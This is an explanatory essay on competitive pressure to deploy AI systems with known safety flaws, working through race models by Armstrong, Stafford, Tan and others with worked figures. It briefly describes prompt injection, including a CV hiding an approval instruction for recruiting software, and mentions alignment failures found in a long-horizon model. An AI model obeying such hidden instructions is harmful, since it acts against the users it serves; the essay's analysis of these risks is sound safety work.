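# Why competitors in an AI race may deploy systems with known, unresolved safety flaws

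## What is a known, unresolved flaw, and when does it pay to deploy with one?

Companies and states that compete over a technology sometimes deploy it with a safety defect they know about, because fixing the defect would take time, reduce performance or cost money. Older cases involve nuclear weapons, spacecraft and airliners, and recent ones involve AI systems. Evidence that a flawed system was deployed does not show that competition was the reason, since a firm with no rivals may also ship a flawed product to save money.

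Suppose an AI developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model it is about to release. Its engineers need three months to fix the flaw, and a rival may release a comparable model in two. The developer can wait for the fix and probably release second, or release now and expose its customers to the flaw.

The timing is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps an index of the overall capability of language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of it for about twelve months. Of the later leaders, OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at slightly more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks. A developer that stops for three months to repair a flaw therefore gives up more time than most leads last. But the same figures can also be read as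 a reason not to take a large risk for the lead, since a rival is likely to end it so soon.

### Known, unknown, misjudged and accepted

A known, unresolved flaw is a safety defect that the people who approve a release know about and that is still in the system when it goes into use. If an engineer has found the defect but the approvers have not heard of it, the organisation has a reporting problem, and its decision to deploy is not evidence of how they weigh danger against delay. A defect discovered after release also counts, from the day the approvers learn of it and leave the system running.

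A flaw is unknown if the people deciding whether to deploy have not heard of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found one. It was using a model trained for long-running tasks internally, on a limited scale, when it saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access, then used what it had learnt to write new tests and add monitoring. If it had kept running the model unchanged, the flaw would have been known and unresolved.

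A flaw is misjudged when the people deciding whether to deploy know about it but think it is rarer or milder than it is. Better measurement would help them, but it would not help with a developer that has measured the flaw correctly and deploys anyway because it has a reason to take the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that this second case exists. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices and their own place in the race, so a general taste for risk cannot explain the results by itself. The paper concludes that safety failures may come from underestimated risk, but also from competition changing the value of taking a risk. A laboratory game cannot show how often either cause operates inside a company, and in practice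 the two probably mix, because people who want to ship have a reason to believe the lowest available estimate of the risk.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after precautions have been taken and that someone has accepted. Every aircraft flight carries some. A known, unresolved flaw can also be a source of residual risk, so calling the danger residual doesn't show that accepting it was justified. A developer has good reason to accept a residual risk when it has already taken the precautions available to it and the intended use can tolerate the remaining danger. A useful check is whether the same people would have accepted the same danger without competitors.

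### Flaws with a costly fix and flaws with no complete fix

Some flaws, such as SQL injection, can be fully repaired, and the only obstacle is the cost. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the commands so that the database never runs it. Yet when these attacks peaked around 2010, few of the websites built on SQL had dealt with the risk, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

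The remediation cost is what a competitor gives up to fix a flaw. It can be a delay, lost performance, money or a narrower release. In the opening example, it is a three-month delay, after which the flaw is gone.

Other flaws have no known complete fix, and two of them affect most current AI systems. The first is prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Prompt injection has no complete fix because a language model only predicts the next fragment of text and, as David C explains, enforces no boundary within its input between instructions to follow and data to read. The second is imperfect alignment, where a system does not reliably do what its developers and users intend. It has no complete fix because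 good behaviour must carry over from training to situations unlike any in training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concedes in *An Alien Mind* that his company has no satisfactory theory of how that happens. He adds that, in his view, no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

A developer with a flaw of this sort cannot choose to fix it first. It can delay, or it can release something narrower.

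Delay helps only if researchers learn something in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effects of delay among competing AI labs. Slower development gives safety research time to build up knowledge, which lowers the danger of every later, stronger model. It also prolongs exposure to the models already in use, so whether delay reduces the total danger depends on which effect is larger.

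A narrower release means taking abilities away. For prompt injection, David C recommends conventional safeguards, outside the language model, that limit what the system can do. He cites a simple proposal from social media that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger would. An e-mail assistant built that way could summarise a message from outside but could not use sensitive tools in response to it. The Record reports that the person who proposed this acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C calls the remaining danger a residual risk, and advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security cannot tolerate that risk. Companies including OpenAI have still released products with this risk. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that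 prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The safety–performance tradeoff

With both sorts of flaw, a developer faces a safety–performance tradeoff, in which the safer version of the technology arrives later or does less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models this tradeoff in a race between two states to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait.

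Suppose a state has the middle of the model's three levels of knowledge and gets the first attempt. Under their illustrative values, the modest version wins 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time, and leads to nothing decisive in the remaining half of cases. If the most capable version carries a 20% risk of disaster, a figure within the range they examine, it wins 75% of the time. Choosing it over the modest version therefore raises the state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the risk of disaster by 15.

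Waiting is the third option. Each period brings a 25% chance of reaching the next level of knowledge, and at the highest level the state can no longer cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues quote Geist and Lohn, who expect a similar pattern in military AI, with the most danger during a "break-in period" right after a new capability appears and less as users learn. Competition tempts a state to deploy before the break-in period is over.

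Researchers have measured the tradeoff directly for prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares eight defences by how often attacks succeed, how useful the AI agent remains, and how much time and computation the defence uses. None combines high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Defences that work on the text alone are quick, but sophisticated attacks get past them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, also finds partial reductions in risk and no general solution, but warns that results are hard to compare because the studies use different agents, attacks and measures of success. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue informally that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. If they are right, better engineering can reduce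 the tradeoff between safety and usefulness here but never eliminate it.

### A rule for when deploying now pays

The rule below illustrates how much danger a developer in the opening example would accept in order to release first. The rule doesn't come from a published model, and its probabilities are invented, but it uses the scale of values that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the teams in its model of an AI race.

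On that scale, a safe win is worth 1 to the developer and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the developer thinks the rival's victory is. At e = 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it would find the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If the developer deploys now, it wins with probability p₁, and if it wins, the flaw causes a disaster with probability d. If it fixes the flaw first, it wins with the lower probability p₀, and its win is safe. Whenever it loses, the rival wins safely. On average the two choices are then worth:

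Deploying now: p₁(1 − d) + (1 − p₁)(1 − e)

Fixing first: p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − e)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves e(p₁ − p₀) − p₁d. Deploying now pays when this is above zero, which happens when

d < e(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Let p₁ be 0.5 and p₀ be 0.3, and imagine ten such races. A developer wins five of them if it always deploys now and three if it always fixes the flaw first, so deploying now brings two extra wins. At e = 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to the developer, so each extra win adds a full point. Each disaster subtracts a full point. Two disasters among the five wins would cancel the gain from deploying now, so the developer tolerates a risk of up to 40%.

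At e = 0.5, the rival's victory is still worth half a point, so the two extra wins gain only half a point each, or one point in total. That offsets one disaster among five wins, so the tolerated risk falls to 20%. At e = 0, haste gains nothing, so the developer tolerates no risk.

How much the fix lowers the chance of winning matters as much as enmity does. If the repair took three weeks, and waiting lowered that chance only from 0.5 to 0.45, the tolerated risk at e = 0.5 would drop from 20% to 5%.

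Enmity could in principle exceed 1 if a competitor would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider that case. Stafford and colleagues also keep enmity below 1, arguing that the leaders of two hostile states would probably each prefer the other's dominance to mutual annihilation.

### When the rival's system is dangerous too

The example so far has assumed that the rival's system is safe whenever the rival wins. If e stays at 0.5 but the rival's system would cause a disaster 20% of the time, a rival win is worth half a point only 80% of the time, or 0.4 on average. Each extra win for the developer then gains 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the two extra wins gain 1.2. Spread over five wins, that raises the tolerated risk from 20% to 24%.

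This calculation underlies a familiar defence of racing, that it is better for us to get there first than for someone more careless to do so. In Stafford and colleagues' model, an actor may deploy a risky technology early partly to prevent its rival from cutting corners.

The defence is only partly right. A developer that cared only about avoiding disaster, whoever won, would have e = 0 and would tolerate a risk of up to 8% against this rival. Early release lowers the total danger only up to that figure. Beyond it, the developer is accepting more total danger in order to win. At the 24% limit, its system is more dangerous than the rival's, and the chance that somebody causes a disaster is 22% if it deploys now and 14% if it fixes the flaw first. The argument also depends on an estimate of the rival's safety work, which an outsider can seldom check and a competitor has some reason to understate.

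### When others bear much of the harm

Another assumption behind the rule is that a disaster leaves the developer with nothing. But customers, bystanders or other countries often bear much of the damage. Suppose, as before, that a rival's win would be safe and e is 0.5, but that the developer keeps half the value of winning after a disaster. Each disaster then takes away half a point, so the one point that haste gains over ten races offsets two disasters instead of one. The tolerated risk doubles from 20% to 40%.

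Gan calls the neglected part of the danger the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving early, while some of the extra danger falls on the other labs. His model has the same multiplying effect. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard, as each of the three labs does in his main case, behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. In the illustration, a developer that counted only a third of the loss would tolerate a 60% risk. Stafford and colleagues use the older term moral hazard for the incentives that arise when harm shifts from the person who decides to someone else.

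The flaw and its danger to the public are the same in all these cases, and only the developer's share of the loss changes. If people outside the race do not care which company wins, and the rival would win safely, then fixing the flaw first is better for them at any d above zero.

### What the rule leaves out

Developers can often repair a system after release. If so, d should cover only the danger in the months before the repair arrives. That may be far smaller than the danger over the system's whole life, which makes deploying now look better. This reasoning applies to harms that a company can reverse or compensate for, but not to a disaster in the first week. A company can also delay a promised repair once the product is earning money.

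Reputation and liability mostly discourage deploying with a known flaw. If courts or regulators made the developer pay for harm to others, a disaster could leave it worse off than losing the race. If a disaster scores −1, two points below a safe win, the tolerated risk at e = 0.5 halves from 20% to 10%. Buyers may also prefer the product that works. If waiting for the fix does not lower the chance of winning, p₁ − p₀ is zero and no level of risk is worth taking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, accepts that competitors can reason their way into collective danger, but denies that competition always reduces safety, because incentives, liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

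Unlike the developer in the example, a real developer doesn't know d, the probability of disaster, and has only a range of estimates. For a new kind of system, that range may run from well below the threshold to well above it. If the estimates are unbiased, the developer can use their average, because the rule is linear in d. But they may well be biased, since they often come from the organisation that wants to release. A few more weeks of testing might narrow the range, but the rule doesn't account for the value of learning more before the choice becomes hard to undo.

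The rule also assumes that a fix removes the flaw entirely, which isn't true of prompt injection or imperfect alignment. Suppose that three months of work would still leave a 10% risk of disaster. Fixing first is then worth less, so at e = 0.5 the risk a developer would tolerate to deploy now rises from 20% to 26%.

Finally, p₀ depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation, but the rule treats both chances of winning as fixed. The rule also assumes an all-or-nothing prize, although several AI companies can sell good products in the same year. A company that can live comfortably in second place has a low e.

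### Four questions for a real case

Nobody can look up e, p₁ or d for a real decision by a company or government. But four simpler questions can be answered from documents and testimony, and they apply to every case, whether it concerns a warhead or a chatbot.

A claim that a flaw was known should specify who approved the deployment and what they had heard about the flaw by that date. A warning that never reached them points to a failure of communication, while a warning they read and discounted may mean that they misjudged the flaw.

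Whether deploying with a known flaw is evidence of competitive pressure depends partly on what the developer would have given up to fix it. A fix may take months or money, reduce the system's capability, or force a smaller release. If no complete fix existed, what matters is how much the developer would have lost by waiting or by narrowing the system's use. If a week's work would have removed the flaw, deploying with it is better evidence of carelessness than of competitive pressure, unless that week decided the race.

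When checking whether the people who decided to deploy cited a rival, records from the time carry more weight than memoirs, because a rival makes a convenient excuse afterwards. Even a sincere mention does not prove that the rival made the difference, since a budget, an election or a promised launch date can create just as much pressure, and a lack of any mention in the records also proves little.

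The outcome of a deployment includes whether the flaw caused harm, whether anyone repaired it later, and whether deploying early brought the advantage the deciders wanted. A good outcome is weak evidence that they chose well, because a flaw with a 20% chance of causing disaster causes none four times out of five. People who deploy a flawed system once without disaster may take that as proof that the risk was small.

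## How does one competitor's shortcut spread to the others?

A developer's chance of winning a race depends partly on how much safety work its rivals do. If one of them skips a precaution and gains time, the others fall behind, and each has to decide again whether its own precautions are worth the delay. Armstrong and colleagues calculated where this process ends, in a model published as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Most of the later models discussed here cite their model.

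### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

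The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which seldom changes who wins if μ is 10. If μ is 0.5, that team beats any fully safe team, however capable.

As before, a firm values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm gets 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it, so the model assumes that a disaster harms them all equally.

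Suppose two teams have μ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If the first team lowers its safety to 0.90, its chance of winning rises to 56%. A tenth of its wins now end in disaster, but its expected value still rises slightly, to 0.51. The second team's expected value falls to 0.44, even though it has changed nothing. The second team's best reply is to lower its own safety even further, to 0.84. The first team then does best at 0.80 and the second at 0.78, and the cuts get smaller until both teams reach 0.75.

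At a safety level of 0.75, neither team can gain by changing its own level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each team again wins half the time, but a quarter of the wins end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is only 0.375. The first cut gained less than 0.01 for the team that made it, and the replies left both teams 0.125 worse off. Armstrong and colleagues mention such a ratchet but calculate only its end point. The steps above follow from their assumptions.

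### Where the cutting stops

To find the end point for any number of teams, suppose they all have safety level s and one lowers its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The winner is safe with probability s, and the team values its own safe win by e more than a rival's, so each extra win is worth se to it. The team therefore gains εse/μ.

The cut also adds risk to the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins 1/n of them, and each such win is now more dangerous by ε, so the loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

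s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.75, and the probability of disaster is 25%. Above that level, teams gain more than they lose by cutting safety further, so they keep cutting. Below it, they would do better to restore some precautions, because winning is too dangerous to be worth much.

The number of teams affects only what a team loses by cutting safety. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its own wins more dangerous, while it gains as much from a cut as before. Safety falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70%.

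### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two further cases. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
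| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

When a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at e = 1, that is x/2. Strong teams give up half their capability for precautions, which brings their scores closer to those of weaker teams. The scores then fall within a range half as wide, so the same cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much. The better of two teams has an average capability of 1.0 and therefore an average safety level of 0.5, which is why the table shows 50%.

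When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning at just under that level would be worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and above that level the second team does better by overtaking. A leader with a lead of 0.3 at e = 1 is therefore limited to a safety level of 0.3, even though it knows it is ahead.

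Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, but by different amounts. In the public case, halving e doubles the leader's safety, as long as that safety stays below 1. In the private case with two teams, halving e raises the leader's safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. This is why public information is more dangerous than private information at e = 1 but less dangerous at e = 0.5.

Adding a team can sometimes make disaster less likely. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the disaster probability is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues do not find this effect in the other two information cases.

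In their model, the race is always safest when competitors are ignorant of capabilities, but this result depends on how the race works. According to Gan's summary of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain when two firms can hold back together.

### More firms sharing the same resources

In the Armstrong model, each additional team brings its own capability, so a race with more teams also has more total talent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of more competitors from the effect of more total resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources,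 they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

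Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, it can make AGI safer, because they spend part of the addition on precautions. Beyond the critical number, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

### Deploying because the rival would

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines why a competitor might deploy a system even when it expects to lose by doing so. Two states are racing to AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a value V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. On average the two states then receive:

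Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so the size of the disaster does not affect a state's choice between leading and following. The state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

With invented values of I = 1, π = 0.5, D = 10 and S = 0, that threshold is 2, but V would have to exceed 12 for deployment to have a positive expected payoff. If V is 6, the expected payoff is −3 for the leader and −5 for the follower, so each state would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region. Doubling D to 20, for example, raises the upper threshold to 22 but leaves the lower one at 2.

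Tan contrasts the AGI race he describes with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike avoids the destruction of war, so it becomes more cautious as the potential destruction grows. In the AGI race, a state that waits still suffers any disaster its rival causes.

The result depends on the rival deploying now if the first state does not. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the option of both states waiting while safety research would raise π. He defends this by treating the race as already under way, with the rival accelerating by default. He notes that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at the choice before a race begins, finds that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

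It also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If S were 0.25, the lower threshold in the example would double to 4, and at S = 0.5 no prize would be large enough to make leading better than following. S is above zero where several AI companies share a market.

A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it puts the rival's chance of deploying safely at 0.45 and its own at 0.5. If D is 10, its threshold falls from 2 to 1. If D is 20, the threshold falls to 0, and the state would deploy a system of no value just to keep the rival from deploying one. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

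### Copying what pays

The competitors described so far calculate their best choice, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that developers copy others who are doing better. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs. Some always take precautions and some never do. A third group takes precautions in the first round, then repeats what its rival did in the round before.

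In the model's main example, two developers share a market that pays 4 per round, in proportion to their speed. Safety precautions cost a developer 1 per round, and skipping them lets it work 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being exposed in each round, and if exposed it earns nothing for that round. The first developer to finish wins 10,000. Finishing takes a safe developer 100 rounds and an unsafe one about 67. A developer that has been unsafe throughout has probability p of losing everything it has gained.

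At p = 0.6, counting only the prize because the market income is tiny beside it, the average gains per round are these:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe developer does better than a safe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so others copy it. Once all of them are unsafe, each earns 30, though each would earn 50 if all were safe.

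Unsafe play wins in this way when p is between 0.33 and 0.78. Below the lower limit, 1 − 1/1.5, developers gain more from the extra speed than they lose to setbacks, so they are better off if all are unsafe. Above the upper limit, 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), setbacks are so common that safe play spreads by itself. The 3 comes from adding up results against both kinds of rival. A safe developer gets half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total before counting setbacks.

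These limits do not change if developers copy a rival's shortcut, because the rival's one-round head start is enough for it to finish first. With five developers in each race, the lower limit stays the same but the upper limit rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer who cuts corners and wins.

Two features of the model limit its use to a regulator. "Better off" refers to the developers' own average gains, so the finding that everyone should be unsafe below p = 0.33 ignores the harm a failure might do to anyone else. The speed advantage also matters much less in a long race. When the prize is a million rounds away, income from each round outweighs the prize and safe strategies usually prevail. Han and colleagues even find cases in which developers would be better off taking more risks.

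In another version of the model, a safe developer loses all or part of its gains when its unsafe rival has a disaster. This did not change the limits in the short race, because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would have lost the prize anyway and had few gains left to lose.

How far a shortcut spreads depends partly on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers on networks where each raced only against its neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as when every developer raced against every other. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer in almost all settings. The handful of companies at the front of AI compete directly with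 one another, which resembles the fully connected case more than the scale-free one. Smaller firms that each deal with one or two large ones may be closer to the scale-free case.

### One known defect instead of a dial

In these models, competitors either adjust their level of safety before the race ends or follow one safety habit throughout. The same is true of the laboratory race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which every unsafe round adds to the risk that the winner loses everything. A developer that has found one defect has a narrower decision, which is whether to fix it or deploy with it. How far the fix sets the developer back depends on the defect, whereas in the Armstrong model each point of safety lowers the score by exactly one point.

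It is possible to adapt the Armstrong model to this decision. Let two developers have the same defect, with μ = 1.5, e = 1 and no information about capability, and let a complete fix cost 0.3 points of score, an invented figure. If only one of them fixes the defect, the other wins 68% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer can then expect:

| | Rival fixes first | Rival deploys now |
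|---|---|---|
| Fix first | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Deploy now, 20% risk of disaster | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Deploy now, 30% risk of disaster | 0.48 | 0.35 |

At a 20% risk, deploying is better whatever the rival does, and each developer ends up with 0.40 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both fixed the defect. At 30%, or any risk between about 26% and 36%, the best choice is to do the same as the rival. Two developers who expect each other to fix the defect will both fix it, but if one deploys without fixing it, the other does best to follow. Above 36%, fixing is always better.

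The original model's central conclusion therefore still holds in this adaptation. When a rival deploys with the defect, a developer will tolerate more risk, and this is true for any sacrifice the fix requires and any enmity above zero. But the shortcut spreads more abruptly here. Teams in the original model lower their safety together in small steps, while in this adaptation a developer may refuse to deploy with the defect until one rival's release changes its decision.

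The table also shows why records that never mention a rival are weak evidence that competition played no part. At a 20% risk, the developer deploys without waiting to see what its rival does, even though competition is its only reason for haste. None of the models can show that competition was the reason in a real case, because they all assume a competitive motive. A lab with no rivals could still be impatient because it prefers earlier gains to later ones. Gan's calculation lists this preference, called discounting, separately from the contest between labs and the hazard externality.

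Having more rivals still raises the risk a developer will tolerate. If five developers share the defect and four fix it, the one that deploys without fixing it wins 40% of the time instead of 20%. It would tolerate a risk of up to 50%, compared with 26% when it has a single rival.

Tan's claim that the size of the disaster makes no difference is harder to apply to AI developers, because it assumes that the rival's system is just as dangerous and that a state that holds back can't deploy a safe version later. In the adapted race, a developer that fixes the defect still wins 32% of the time against a rival that deploys without fixing it. Those wins are safe, so the size of the disaster does affect the developer's choice. Tan's argument fits better where no complete fix exists and every competitor has the same flaw, as with prompt injection and imperfect alignment.

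The exact percentages for the three information cases do not apply to the decision to release a system with a known defect, because they assume that teams finely match their safety level to their capability. They also come from what *Racing to Ruin* (2026) calls a static race, which leaves out observing rivals and coordinating over time. A company with a known defect can often see what its rivals have released, and it may be able to repair its own product after release.

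*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closer to modelling a release decision, because its firms choose when to deploy an AI system under safety risk. It too finds that the advantage of moving first can cause premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are alike. But a firm in the model may also hold its system back so that a rival deploys first and takes the risk of finding out how dangerous the technology is.

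## Who cuts corners first, the leader or the one behind?

Most of the models so far start the competitors as equals or let chance decide who is stronger. A competitor that is behind, or laggard, has different reasons to take risks than a leader does. Stafford and colleagues compare leaders and laggards in their model of a race between two states.

In that model, each state can see the other's level of knowledge, and a deployment is more dangerous the closer it comes to the limit of what the state knows. With the illustrative values used earlier, a leader at the middle level can deploy the modest version with a 5% risk of disaster. A laggard at the lowest level can build nothing more advanced than the modest version, and deploying it carries a 20% risk. A state at the highest level can deploy safely, and it is certain to win if its rival has not reached that level.

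### When the laggard gambles

Suppose the leader will reach the highest level in the next period. The laggard can wait and lose, or it can deploy now. If its attempt has no decisive result, the leader wins one period later. The table below shows what each choice is worth to three laggards, on the earlier scale, where a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. The table simplifies the model, in which neither state knows when it will learn more.

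| Laggard | Enmity | Chance of winning if it deploys | Chance of disaster if it deploys | Value of waiting | Value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hostile | 0.6 | 30% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Capable but less hostile | 0.3 | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hostile but far behind | 0.6 | 5% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Only the capable and hostile laggard gambles. In this simplified race, a competitor does better by deploying when the risk of disaster is less than e times the chance that the attempt ends the race, in either victory or disaster. For that laggard, the product is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, which exceeds the 20% risk. For each of the others, the product is only 15%.

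More hostility can therefore make up for less capability, but only up to a point. A laggard with e below 0.2 would not accept a 20% risk no matter how good its technology was. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race, who gives up if far behind but may still win by cutting a corner if only a little behind.

### Why the leader may hurry too

If the laggard stayed out, the leader in this example could wait one period and win safely. Against the capable and hostile laggard, waiting is worth only 0.62 to an equally hostile leader, because the laggard may win or cause a disaster first. Deploying the most capable version at once is worth 0.78, despite a 20% risk of disaster, while deploying the modest version is worth 0.68. In the model, the state that deploys the more capable version makes the first attempt, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt neither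 wins nor causes a disaster.

The leader therefore takes a risk it would have avoided without the laggard. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 78%, but the total chance of disaster is 21%, compared with 20% if only the laggard had deployed.

The leader cuts corners partly because it would suffer from a disaster the laggard caused. If a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and the other state went on to win, the leader in this example would do best with the modest version and its 5% risk. Stafford and colleagues find that when risks are private like this, the motive to forestall a reckless rival disappears, although the wish to win can still make both states careless. As an example of mostly private risk, they cite the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

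### When a close race is safer

A hostile laggard may become more careful once it catches up. It can then deploy the same modest capability at a 5% risk instead of 20%, and it no longer expects to lose if it waits. When enmity is high, a tie can therefore be safer than a race with a capable laggard.

At moderate enmity, the laggard instead waits while it is behind, and both states deploy the modest version once they are level, so the danger rises when the laggard catches up. At very low enmity, both wait until one of them has mastered the technology. Two evenly matched states that wait each lose half the time, so deploying early spares each of them, on average, only half the harm of a defeat. With the illustrative values, neither deploys early if enmity (e) is 0.2 or less.

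These patterns also appear when Stafford and colleagues add more states or remove the perfectly safe level of knowledge. With three states and intermediate values, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard. Outsiders might therefore reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too broadly and suggest reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a companion model of a pact in which the laggard forgoes one technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

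In the model, the laggard can wait but can never drop out of the race for good, and this limitation may matter a great deal. Stafford and colleagues expect that if the laggard could quit, corner-cutting would peak around the point where one side is about to give up.

### How a partial fix can raise the total risk

A state that is holding back a technology because it is dangerous may deploy it once it becomes somewhat safer. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

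In one example, a leader and a laggard have an enmity of 0.3. Deploying a modest version, one within a state's knowledge, carries a fixed 5% risk, while the risk of deploying the most capable version a state can build varies. When the risk of the most capable version is above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind, and both deploy the modest version if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both states deploy their most capable version once they are level. Below 17%, both deploy their most capable version from the start.

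In the model, when the most capable version carries a 25% risk, the whole race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If researchers cut that risk to 15%, the chance of disaster rises to about 16%, because both states stop waiting. Further safety improvements lower the chance of disaster to about 11% when the risk is 10%, and to about 5% when the risk is 5%, the lowest value in the example. That is still slightly higher than before the research began.

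Risk compensation stops once both states deploy their most capable version at every stage, because neither can become less cautious. Bitter rivals reach that point at a higher level of danger than mild rivals do, because they would deploy the technology anyway. Safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the total risk between bitter rivals than between mild ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial improvement until it is large enough, or try to make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

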